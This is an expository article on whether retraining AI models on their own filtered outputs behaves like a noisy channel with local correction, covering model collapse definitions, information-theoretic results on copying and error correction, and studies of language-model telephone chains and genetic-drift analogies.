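# Retraining AI models on their own filtered outputs: does it behave like a noisy channel with local correction?

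## What is a filtered retraining loop, and what would it mean for it to preserve fidelity?

A generative model is a program that learns patterns in text, images or other data and produces new items of the same kind. Developers can use its output to train another model, and that model's output to train the next. A filtered retraining loop adds a selection step to this procedure, in which a rule discards some of the generated material before each training run. One pass through the loop is called a generation, and the chain of models is called a lineage.

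A filtered retraining loop resembles relaying a message through a noisy channel. Each copy adds errors, and someone at each relay station repairs whatever looks damaged. A repairer who has only the latest copy can make it legible, but the repaired text may not match the original. Models that learn from their predecessors may have the same problem.

### One generation, step by step

Call the current model $M_k$. It produces a batch of items $D_k$, usually in response to a fixed list of prompts. A filter goes through the batch one item at a time and keeps a subset $D'_k$. The verdict that the filter applies comes from a verifier $V$, which may be a person, another model or an ordinary program such as a calculator. The developer then trains $M_{k+1}$ on the kept items, and the cycle starts again:

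$$D_k \sim M_k, \qquad D'_k = \{x \in D_k : V(x) = 1\}, \qquad M_{k+1} = \mathrm{Train}(B_k,\, D'_k)$$

Here $V(x)=1$ means that the verifier accepts item $x$, and $B_k$ stands for the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) from which training starts.

This scheme leaves several choices open, and results for one setting often don't carry over to another. One choice is what to do with old data. In the formula above, each generation's data replaces the last, so $M_{k+1}$ learns only from the output of $M_k$. The alternative is to accumulate data by adding each model's output to the original data and the output of all earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that accumulation is much closer to what happens on the internet, where old data remains after each training run, and the choice largely determines whether errors grow without limit. They also describe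 an intermediate option, in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of it.

Real data can also keep entering the mix. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, treat the source of the next training set as a weighted blend. If $Q_k$ is the distribution from which the training data of $M_k$ came, and $Q_0$ the original one, their blend amounts to

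$$Q_{k+1} = c\,Q_0 + b\,Q_k + a\,M_k, \qquad a+b+c = 1,$$

with shares that may change from one generation to the next. Pure replacement is the case $a = 1$. One thing the formula hides is that a developer can supply the original share, $c$, by rereading an old file or by collecting new human data. Only the second brings in anything that the first model's training set lacked.

A developer also chooses the starting point $B_k$, either restarting every generation from the same base model or continuing from the weights of the last one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a small language model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained it on pairs of answers, with the latest model's answer marked as better and the original model's as worse. The trait often grew when they continued from the last weights,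 in some runs to an extreme, but the growth mostly vanished when they restarted from the base model each time. However, Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a 2023 proof by Bertrand and others in which continuing from the last weights stabilises the loop, because it keeps each model close to its predecessor. They know of no developer who has pre-trained a frontier model that way.

Finally, loops differ in where the verdict comes from. A proof checker or a human expert may bring in knowledge that the lineage lacks, while a model that grades its own answers appears to bring in none. A loop is closed when it receives no fresh data from outside and uses no independent verifier after the first generation.

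### Where such loops run today

Developers run many of these loops on purpose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and placed 340 of them in a category where a model generates data, rewards or teaching signals for its own further training. Much of this work builds on a method called STaR, which samples worked solutions from a model, keeps the ones that reach the correct answer, trains the model on those, and repeats. This filter is crude because a solution with bad reasoning passes if it happens to reach the correct answer. A later method, ReST-MCTS\*, therefore scores the intermediate steps as well.

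Other loops in the survey rely on the model itself. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model both writes the responses and judges them. Self-Verified Distillation starts from questions without known answers and keeps the answers that the model accepts as correct when prompted a second time. Roe and colleagues point out that ordinary preference training also uses earlier models, either to write the candidate answers or to rank them. Chen and colleagues find that greater demonstrated improvement goes with stronger checks, where formal verifiers are the strongest and a model's unaided judgment of its own work is the weakest. How much the largest laboratories use such loops is harder to establish, because outsiders know only what those laboratories publish.

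A loop can also form without anyone planning it. People post model output on the web, and developers collect web text to train the next models. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimate that by mid-2025 roughly 35 percent of newly published websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text, up from about zero before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They drew addresses from the Internet Archive for 33 successive months, sampling in a way that offset the Archive's growth and its tilt towards popular domains. For each address they took the oldest stored snapshot, extracted the main text and kept the longest paragraph. They dropped non-English text and paragraphs under 100 words, then ran the rest through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that had outperformed three others in their own tests. In their test of text length, Pangram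 made no mistakes on passages above 50 words, but that test used only 20 generated and 20 human texts per length band.

That figure is for new pages, and estimates for the whole web, old pages included, disagree. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English pages sampled in July 2026. The share was 35 percent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the same as in Dolezal's study, but the Pew Research Center itself says only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same web archive, Common Crawl, and put the AI-generated share at about 24 percent of pages in all languages in August 2026, and at 33 percent of English-only pages.

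Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector error and the Pew team did not, which explains part of the difference but cannot explain most of it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector both teams used catches about 73 percent of fully generated English text, so correcting for the text it misses would raise Pew's 10 percent only to about 14. Differences in the detection threshold and in which pages count presumably matter too.

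None of these numbers measures the share of generated text in an actual training set, which depends on how a developer filters and weights the crawl. The web also mixes the output of many models, and people filter that output when they decide what to post, using criteria nobody has written down. Dolezal and colleagues leave open whether damage seen in a single lineage would appear in such a mixture.

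### "Model collapse" and its rival definitions

That damage is usually called model collapse. Shumailov's group used the term in a 2023 preprint, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made it widely known. Its central experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The team first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, or word pieces, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations.

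In one condition they kept no original data after the first round, and the models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. In the other they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data each round, and the decline was minor. In one published sample, the first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled but recognisable sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the output contained more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and also a small but growing share of text that it would never have produced.

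Three features of the experiment limit what it can show about filtered loops. First, it had no filter. Second, the team generated text by beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random, so some of the shift towards likely text may come from the decoding and not from the retraining. Third, the team used real Wikipedia passages as prompts, so the loop was not fully closed.

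Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose the rare cases (the "tails" of the distribution), from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and is often far less varied. They attribute both to three sources of error: finite samples, models too limited to represent the data, and imperfect training procedures.

Other researchers have used the term differently. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions, in three loose families.

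| Family | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | The error rises catastrophically (often with no threshold stated) |
| | The error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone |
| | The error grows without bound over the generations |
| Shape of the output | Variety shrinks towards zero |
| | Whole clusters of the real data vanish or blur together |
| | Rare cases disappear |
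| | Items appear that the real data could not contain |
| Value of more data | Extra training data stops helping at the expected rate |

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. One group trained an image model on generated faces and saw its error double by the fifth generation, then level off. They reported collapse because the error had risen. A second group looked at the same figure and reported that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. The Wikipedia experiment is open to the same disagreement. On Schaeffer's reading, its perplexity rose, fell back and settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. This is not collapse if the word means unbounded error, but it is if the word only requires strange new text to appear.

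Even within one proof, the definitions can measure separate effects. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of points drawn from the previous curve. The curve's width shrinks to zero, and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, not because the width shrinks.

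Their paper did not settle the terminology. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defined collapse differently, as the final model's parameters almost certainly ending up some minimum distance from the true ones. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still found no general definition in the field. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that collapse is generally considered irreversible, while Schaeffer's group holds that developers can readily avoid several of its best-known forms, but these claims are partly about different things.

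### Three things "fidelity" can mean

Whether a loop preserves fidelity depends on what it is supposed to preserve, which could be validity, distributional fidelity or traceability. Validity is a property of a single item: the sentence is grammatical, the sum is correct, or the program runs. Distributional fidelity is a property of the output as a whole, which should have the same variety and proportions as the original data, including rare cases. Traceability means that someone who has only a model from a late round of retraining, or its output, can tell which source it descends from.

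Suppose two schools each supply an archive of correct additions. The first has mostly single-digit sums and a few three-digit ones, and the second has mostly three-digit sums and a few single-digit ones. A developer starts one lineage from each archive, with a calculator as the verifier. Many generations later, both lineages produce only "2 + 2 = 4". The calculator has never passed a wrong sum, so validity is perfect. Distributional fidelity is lost because almost every sum in either archive has disappeared. Traceability is also lost because the two lineages produce the same output. If the second lineage had ended on "300 + 500 = 800" instead, its distribution would be just as ruined, but anyone who knew the two archives could make a good guess at which one it came from.

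Four of the eight definitions of collapse are about the shape of the output and mostly concern distributional fidelity. Another, about impossible items, touches on validity. None of them measures traceability. The natural measure of traceability is mutual information, the average number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another.

Take a fair coin. Anna flips it and Ben writes down a result. If Ben always copies what Anna got, his note settles a question that had two equally likely answers, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if Ben always writes the opposite, because a reader who knows his habit can reverse it. If he copies correctly nine times in ten, the note is still good evidence but no longer settles the matter. The general formula,

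$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

then gives about 0.53 bits, with $X$ for Anna's flip and $Y$ for Ben's note. And if Ben ignores Anna and flips a coin of his own, the value is zero.

In that last case, each of Ben's notes is still a proper "heads" or "tails", and over a year they come out about half and half, just as Anna's flips do. The notes keep both validity and distributional fidelity, but they carry no information about what Anna got. For the two schools, the choice of archive corresponds to the coin flip. A late model's output carries a full bit about that choice if it always reveals which archive was used, and none once both lineages print the same sum. Decorrelation is the decline of this number towards zero along a chain of copies.

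## What happens to a message that is copied many times through a noisy channel?

Suppose Ben hands his note about Anna's coin to Carla, who copies it for David, and so on down a long line of people. Each person, including Ben, has a small probability $e$ of writing the opposite of what they see, independently of the others. Only Ben saw the coin, so the others cannot tell a wrong note from a right one, and an error remains until a second error reverses it.

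To see how fast the message fades, write heads as $+1$ and tails as $-1$. Each copy multiplies the previous value by a noise factor $N$, which equals $-1$ with probability $e$ and $+1$ otherwise, so its average is $1-2e$. If $X_0$ is Anna's flip and $X_n$ the $n$-th note, then $X_n = X_0N_1N_2\cdots N_n$. For a fair coin, the correlation between flip and note is the average of their product. Since $X_0^2 = 1$ and the noise factors are independent, that average is

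$$\rho_n = E[X_0X_n] = (1-2e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent, the correlation after 100 copies is $0.98^{100}$, or about 0.13. The hundredth note is right with probability $(1+\rho_n)/2$, about 57 percent, when a blind guess would be right half the time. In bits,

$$I(X_0;X_n) = 1 - h\!\left(\frac{1-\rho_n}{2}\right) \approx \frac{\rho_n^2}{2\ln 2},$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$, and the approximation holds for small correlations. The result is 0.013 bits. A message of a thousand independent bits, copied the same way, would retain about 13 bits of information.

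The copyists have made only one mistake on average, but the message is nearly lost because a reader of the last note cannot know whether the number of mistakes was even or odd, and an odd number reverses the answer. The correlation halves every 34 steps and approaches zero. We call this formula, together with the extensions below, the decorrelation result.

### Why nobody further down the line can restore it

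A clever copyist might hope to work out what the coin really showed. The data processing inequality rules this out. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$X \to Y \to Z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

The proof is short. Count in two ways the information that $Y$ and $Z$ together carry about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

The second term on the left is the information $Z$ adds about $X$ once $Y$ is known. It is zero because $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Y)$.

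*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) summarizes the theorem as "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it." It adds that a channel can still create information, but not about anything earlier in the chain. For example, Carla could rewrite Ben's smudged note neatly and add a date and a signature. Her note would contain more information than Ben's, but it would be no better as evidence about the coin.

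For many kinds of noise, the loss also has a guaranteed minimum. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proves that each noisy step multiplies the mutual information by at most a factor $\alpha$ that depends only on the channel, so at most $\alpha^n of it remains after $n$ steps. For the coin line, $\alpha$ is $(1-2e)^2 = 0.9604$, so at most 0.018 bits remain after 100 copies. The exact figure is 0.013. If some feature of the message always gets through intact, $\alpha$ is 1 and the bound does not guarantee any loss.

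The inequality limits how much information about the source a copy contains, not how hard that information is to use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this point about fixed data in general, noting that a deeper search or a better representation can bring out consequences already implicit in the data. The limit also holds only if the chain is the sole route from the coin to David's note. If David telephones Anna, his note depends on the coin by a second route, and the chain no longer limits what he can know.

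### Voting among copies slows the loss

Errors are easier to stop before they settle in. Let each person write three notes instead of one, each wrong with probability 0.01, and let the next person believe the majority. The vote fails only if at least two of the three notes are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

After 100 steps the correlation is now about 0.94 instead of 0.13. More notes help further:

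| Notes per step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Steps until the correlation halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | about 1,160 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | about 35,000 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | about 1 million |

For any fixed number of notes, the majority still has some probability $p > 0$ of being wrong, so $(1-2p)^n$ still goes to zero as $n$ grows. Fixed redundancy changes only how fast this happens.

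In the table, each extra pair of notes makes the message last about thirty times as long, so the number of notes needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps the message must last. If the number of notes keeps growing at that pace, with a large enough constant, the chance of a failed vote at step $k$ can shrink faster than $1/k^2$. Those chances then add up to a finite total, so part of the correlation survives forever.

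That calculation assumes that each person sees every note from the step before. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, instead studied a model in which each person receives notes from three randomly chosen members of the previous layer and passes on the majority. The message is a single bit, and each note is wrong with probability $\delta$. They proved that if $\delta$ is below 1/6, layers whose size grows with the logarithm of the depth are enough to keep the bit recoverable. Above 1/6, this method loses the bit unless the layers grow exponentially. With more notes per person, the threshold rises towards one half.

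According to the essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, the most important fact about error correction is that a fairly small amount is almost as good as an infinite amount, once the parts are reliable enough. But the essay adds that "error" may be very hard to define in fuzzy matters. The coin line has the same problem when a repairer must judge a copy by its form alone.

### A valid copy can be the wrong one

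Suppose the line uses a code with two valid words, HHH for heads and TTT for tails. Noise sometimes alters a letter, and at each step a repairer changes any damaged word to the nearest valid one. When noise changes HHH to HTH, the repairer correctly restores HHH. But if noise alters two letters and produces TTH, the repairer changes the one remaining correct letter and passes on TTT. This removes the last trace of the original, and later repairers can't detect the error because TTT is a valid word.

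This is the three-note vote with letters instead of notes. If noise alters each letter about 2.6 percent of the time, the chance of changing from one valid word to the other is about 0.002 per step. After 500 steps, the correlation with the original is $(1-0.004)^{500}$, about 0.13. All 500 repaired copies would still pass a validity check, and the overall proportions would look right too, as they did when Ben flipped his own coin.

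Slips can be more likely in one direction than the other. Suppose HHH turns into TTT with probability 0.003 and TTT into HHH with probability 0.001. The difference between lines that began with heads and lines that began with tails shrinks at the same rate as before, by a factor of $1-0.003-0.001$ per step. But the copies now settle at three-quarters TTT whatever the coins showed, so late copies reflect the channel's error rates and give no information about the source.

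A repairer who kept a copy of the original word could correct every error by comparing against it. Even one comparison every 50 steps would keep the correlation above 0.8 indefinitely. When a single letter is damaged, this repairer makes the same correction as one who knows only the list of valid words. But if the damage has produced another valid word, only the repairer with the copy can detect it.

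### Where local correction does preserve a message

Local correction can work very well without using the original message. In the best-known successes, the message is stored in many places at once, and the correction rule repairs each place by comparing it with others.

In 1956 John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable circuit from unreliable parts. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) describes his solution. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and at intervals he inserted a small circuit called a restoring organ. If the fraction of incoming wires that are wrong is below $5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the failure rate of a single gate, the fraction that are wrong afterwards is below $2\varepsilon$. The width of the bundles must be proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size. The correction works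 without access to the original message, but it is not local in space because the wires must be shuffled at random.

The reason for a threshold shows up in a simplified version. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the wires in a very wide bundle is wrong, and every new wire takes the majority of three old ones through a gate that fails with probability $e$. The new fraction is

$$f(p) = e + (1-2e)(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

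A bundle that starts out correct settles at about 1.03 percent wrong wires when $e = 0.01$, and at about 15 percent when $e = 0.1$. Errors keep occurring, but the voting removes them as fast as they arrive. When $e$ is 1/6 or more, the share of wrong wires always settles at one half, and the bit is lost. Makur and colleagues report that von Neumann got the 1/6 figure from a heuristic argument of this kind, and that his rigorous proof covered only failure rates below 0.0073.

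Andrei Toom solved a version in which every comparison is strictly local. Each cell in an infinite grid holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell adopts the majority value of a few neighbours, then flips with a small probability. All cells start at 0, and the problem is to determine whether the grid's later states still show this. Islands of 1s that noise creates by chance could erase that information.

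In one dimension, a simple majority vote fails. A cell at the end of an island has itself and one neighbour on the island's side, so the vote never moves the end. Only noise moves it, at random, and other islands appear in the meantime. In two dimensions, a vote among a cell and its four nearest neighbours leaves a square island unchanged when there is no noise. Unbiased noise slowly wears the square down, but noise that favours 1s even slightly makes large islands grow.

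Toom's rule sets each cell to the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Any island of wrong cells fits inside a right triangle with its right angle at the south-west. Island cells on the triangle's long side have both their northern and eastern neighbours outside the island, so the rule flips them. The long side therefore moves inwards by one cell per step, and the island disappears in a time proportional to its size. A small amount of noise slows the shrinking but doesn't stop it, even if the noise is biased.

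Toom proved that such a grid keeps its starting value forever if the noise is weak enough, and Gács writes that in simulations a flip rate of 0.06 appears to be low enough. The noise need not be fully independent, but the probability that any particular $k$ cells all fail must be at most $\varepsilon^k$, which rules out a common cause that makes many cells fail together. The grid must also be infinite, because a finite one eventually loses its starting value, though the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's size.

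For a single line of cells, researchers long conjectured that noise would eventually erase any stored message. Georgii Kurdyumov sketched a counterexample in 1978, and Gács worked one out in 1986. The geometry of a line doesn't help correct errors, so correction has to come from how the cells are organised. In Gács (2018), *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, the cells form blocks, and each block simulates one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. The cells of that automaton form blocks which simulate a third, and so on without end. Much of the difficulty is in rebuilding this hierarchy after noise has scrambled a stretch of it. Each cell needs a very large number of possible states, and nobody has found a simple version.

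These systems also use a lot of space. Toom's grid uses infinitely many cells to store one bit. Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to protect a whole computation. When the computation is finite, the number of copies of each symbol grows only with the square of the logarithm of the computation's size and duration.

### What survives in the long run

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is a more general result about chains of messages $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \cdots$ in which each message depends only on the one before. Information about $M_0$ cannot increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along the chain, $M_{n+1}$ carries almost as much information about $M_0$ as $M_n$ does.

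Consider what exact equality would require. In the two-way count above, the term $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ would have to be zero, which means that someone who has read the later message learns nothing more about the original from the earlier one. Both messages must then lead a reader to the same beliefs:

$$P(M_0\mid M_n) = P(M_0\mid M_{n+1})$$

for every pair of messages that can occur together. The left side depends only on $M_n$ and the right side only on $M_{n+1}$. Some feature of the earlier message therefore always equals some feature of the later one, and that feature holds everything either message can tell about $M_0$. Wentworth calls such a relation a deterministic constraint. Players of the telephone game who garble every word but never change the number of words would pass on the length of the message forever, and nothing else. A gas in a sealed, insulated box soon loses all trace of where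 its molecules were, but its energy stays the same.

The theorem also explains why every copy can be valid even when all information about the original message has been lost. If a repairer ensures that every copy is well spelled, good spelling always passes from one copy to the next. But the copies would be well spelled whatever the original message was, so their good spelling carries no information about which message that was.

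One exception involves branching copies. Take a piece of string, cut two new pieces to match its length, and throw the old one away. Then cut two pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. No string ever matches its predecessor exactly, so no constraint is deterministic at any step. But the errors partly cancel in the average. Round $j$ involves $2^j$ cuts and adds only $\sigma^2/2^j$ to the variance of the average length, which after $n$ rounds is

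$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \cdots + \frac{\sigma^2}{2^n} = \sigma^2\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right).$$

The average stays as accurate as a single measurement of the first string, however many rounds follow. With an error of 1 millimetre per cut, the average after 20 rounds is off by about 1 millimetre, compared with about 4.5 millimetres for a single chain of copies. The average changes less and less from one round to the next, and the constraint becomes deterministic only in the limit.

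This requires more than a million strings after 20 rounds. Bits also need many copies. Makur and colleagues cite an earlier result that a bit sent down a branching tree stays recoverable if $(1-2\delta)^2$ times the tree's branching number exceeds 1, where $\delta$ is the error rate per copy. For a tree that doubles at each step, the error rate must be below about 15 percent. Voting along the way reduces the required growth in the number of copies from exponential to logarithmic.

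The proof also treats the information as exactly constant from some point on, while real information may converge slowly and never become constant. Suppose the chance of a flip is 0.01 at the first copy, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third, and so on. The correlation then falls at every step but never drops below 0.967. The precise claim has to be about constraints that hold with probability approaching 1, and Wentworth allows for this. A statement about the limit also gives no timescale. A chain with a flip rate of one in a million eventually loses everything, but the correlation takes about 350,000 steps to halve, so the loss over ten copies is negligible. And since the conserved feature in the proof is what a reader would believe about $M_0$, the theorem gives no method for finding which ordinary properties of a message will last.

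### Language models as copyists

Several teams have played the telephone game with language models, giving each call an instruction and the previous text. The models are not trained along the way, so these experiments separate the effect of copying from that of learning. (Learners who must infer a pattern from their predecessor's output may also drift towards what they expected beforehand.) *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) treats each such relay as a chain of the kind described above and shows that a rewriting step can never make two different distributions of starting texts easier to tell apart.

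Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran relays of 50 steps with six models. Depending on the task, the models rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it. Each combination of model and task began from 20 human-written texts, with five runs per text. The team measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line to predict each property's final value from its initial value. A slope of 1 means that the differences between the starting texts survived, and a slope of 0 means that all chains ended at the same value. The slope corresponds to $(1-2e)^n$ in the coin line.

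Every combination had an attractor, the team's term for a value that chains move towards from different starting points. The pull was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text, where the instruction leaves the most freedom. It was stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties. But a text can keep its length and tone while every fact in it changes, so we can learn little about the message itself from these measures.

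*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well facts survive repeated translation. Models translated English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times, and another model judged what share of each version's claims the original supported. That share fell slowly when the other language was French and much faster when it was Thai, more than four times as fast for Llama-3.1-8B on news articles. When the chain mixed several languages and models, the share was between 5 and 8 percent after ten rounds and 4 percent after a hundred.

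In one of the Thai chains, the original report was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the hundredth round, it had become a report about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock. It still reads as a news item, but almost the only original detail left is the number 50,000.

In these experiments, the loss also depended on how random the copying was. When Mohamed and colleagues set the temperature (the setting for random choice among words) almost to zero with Llama and French, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. More restrictive instructions also reduced the loss. Geng and colleagues saw chains without random sampling settle into loops. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". A chain loses no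 more information once it is in such a loop, but if two different originals lead into the same loop, the copies no longer show which original they came from.

With sampling switched on, the same team had GPT-4o-mini rephrase single sentences 500 times in a row. The average chain produced between 104 and 163 distinct sentences, depending on the collection, and at least two-thirds of the chains were still producing new ones in the last 50 steps. This variety is not evidence that a chain retains information about its first sentence, because it can keep producing new sentences indefinitely while moving away from the first.

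Some facts last much longer than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article containing 26 marked details through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. On average 8.8 details survived, and almost all of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every run, while half of the hedged statements were gone after one step. Asking the final model to write for a human reader restored essentially none of the lost details, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

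The same study relayed ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the most and least assertive text shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6, and all ten ended up near 4.4. The originally assertive texts still ended slightly higher, at 4.54, than the hedged ones, at 4.29. The channel sets the level that all the texts approached, just as it set the three-quarters TTT in the lopsided code.

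The instruction in those relays was to share the important parts, which encourages leaving things out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) asked for complete copies instead, and passed briefs of twelve invented facts through six models in a row, in five formats ranging from free prose to structured data. A strong model kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in every format, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61 to 82 percent. Six steps are too few to show what happens in the long run, because a loss of one fact in a thousand per step would be hard to detect after six steps but would halve the total after about 700.

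Zeng also tested whether the small model would correct an error. After the third step of its chains, a program replaced a person's name with a wrong but plausible one. The wrong name survived to the sixth step in 83 to 100 percent of the chains, depending on the format, and the true name survived about equally often where the program had not replaced it. Zeng notes that no other fact in the brief implied the right name, so no reader could have corrected the error, which had turned one valid message into another.

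In a related setting, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, found that access to the original record reduces the loss. Eight agents took turns playing one round each of a small game with hidden rules, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. They learned less than a single agent that played all eight rounds and kept its full history. Liu then let each agent read the record of all earlier rounds before writing its note, with the same length limit. On the games where the loss had been largest, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of it, and the share of the rules contained in one model's notes rose from 24 to 47 percent. This is not a pure relay, because each round adds new observations, but the comparison suggests that most of the loss in those games came from summarizing earlier summaries rather than from summarizing the evidence once.

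A message can survive any number of copies if someone regularly compares them with the original or a faithful record of it. Without such comparisons, local correction can preserve a message when all of the following hold:

- The message exists in many copies or parts whose errors are mostly independent. A number that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps can be enough.
- The error rate of each part stays below the threshold of the correction rule.
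- The rule compares the parts at every step, or often enough to remove errors faster than they spread.
- Valid messages differ from one another in so many parts that noise almost never turns one into another between repairs.

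## Does retraining without a filter lose information the way a noisy channel does?

A loop without a filter has a counterpart for each part of a noisy channel. The message is the distribution behind the original data, or how often each word, fact or kind of image occurs. In each copying step, a model generates a finite batch and the next model is trained on it. The redundancy is the number of items in the batch. Noise enters twice, because a finite batch never has exactly the model's proportions and training never reproduces the batch exactly.

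The data processing inequality applies unchanged to a closed loop. It still applies if every generation restarts from the same base model, provided that the base model does not depend on the original data.

Redundancy fits the analogy less well. A majority vote among copyists restores a slightly damaged word exactly because the code has only a few valid words, which differ greatly from one another. A word's share of the text, however, can take any value between 0 and 1. If it slips from 0.0010 to 0.0009, the new value is as valid as the old one, so the next model copies it. Extra samples make these slips smaller, but nothing corrects them.

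### Chance removes rare forms first

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, solves the simplest case exactly. The "model" is a table of word frequencies. In each generation, $n$ words drawn at random from the table replace a share $a$ of the corpus. If a rare form has share $\mu_k$ now, its next share is

$$\mu_{k+1} = (1-a)\,\mu_k + a\,\frac{S_k}{n}, \qquad S_k \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, \mu_k),$$

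where $S_k$ is the number of times the form comes up in the draw. Its expected next share is exactly $\mu_k$. The variance around that expectation is $a^2\mu_k(1-\mu_k)/n$, and the form is absent from the new batch with probability $(1-\mu_k)^n$. When $a=1$, so that each batch replaces everything, this is the Wright-Fisher process of population genetics, in which every generation is a random sample of the last.

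A form with frequency 0.001 is absent from 1,000 samples with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. Under full replacement, it can then never return. In the other 63 percent of cases, its average share rises to about 0.0016, which keeps the overall average at 0.001. Sampling therefore doesn't lower a rare form's expected frequency, but rare forms still disappear because small counts can easily fall to zero and then stay there.

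The loss of overall variety is much slower. Let $H$ be the probability that two random draws from a distribution differ. Draw twice from a new batch, putting the first item back. With probability $1/n$ you get the same item again, and otherwise you have two independent draws from the previous distribution. Hence

$$E[H_k] = H_0\left(1-\frac1n\right)^k,$$

a formula that Riis's process shares with the inheritance model in Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. It has the same shape as $(1-2e)^n$ for the coin line. With 1,000 samples per generation, variety halves in about 690 generations, and doubling the samples doubles the time. In the coin line, each extra pair of notes multiplied the time by about thirty. This is the price of having no valid words to return to.

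Common items dominate $H$, so it barely reflects the loss of rare ones. With 1,000 samples, one generation lowers the expected $H$ by a tenth of a percent, but a word that made up a thousandth of the text has a 37 percent chance of vanishing.

Researchers have found the parallel with genetic drift several times. *Structural Drift* applied it to chains of learners before the era of deep learning. Le's *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) is the closest quantitative test. Le used a trigram model, which counts how often each word follows the two before it. The first generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each later generation trained on the same amount of its predecessor's output. Le counted how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) still appeared in the training text.

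After 12 generations, the Darwin lineage had kept 20 percent of its rare words and the Melville lineage 18 percent. A simulation that only resampled word frequencies, with no parameters fitted to the results, gave the same two figures and stayed within three percentage points in every generation and condition. Sampling therefore explains practically all of the loss for a model that works by counting.

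Neural networks also make fitting errors, which can speed up or slow down the loss of variety. Gilestro found that small sequence generators spread probability to items they had never seen. They lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, but some of the variety they kept was spurious. An image autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) instead concentrated on its most common outputs, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

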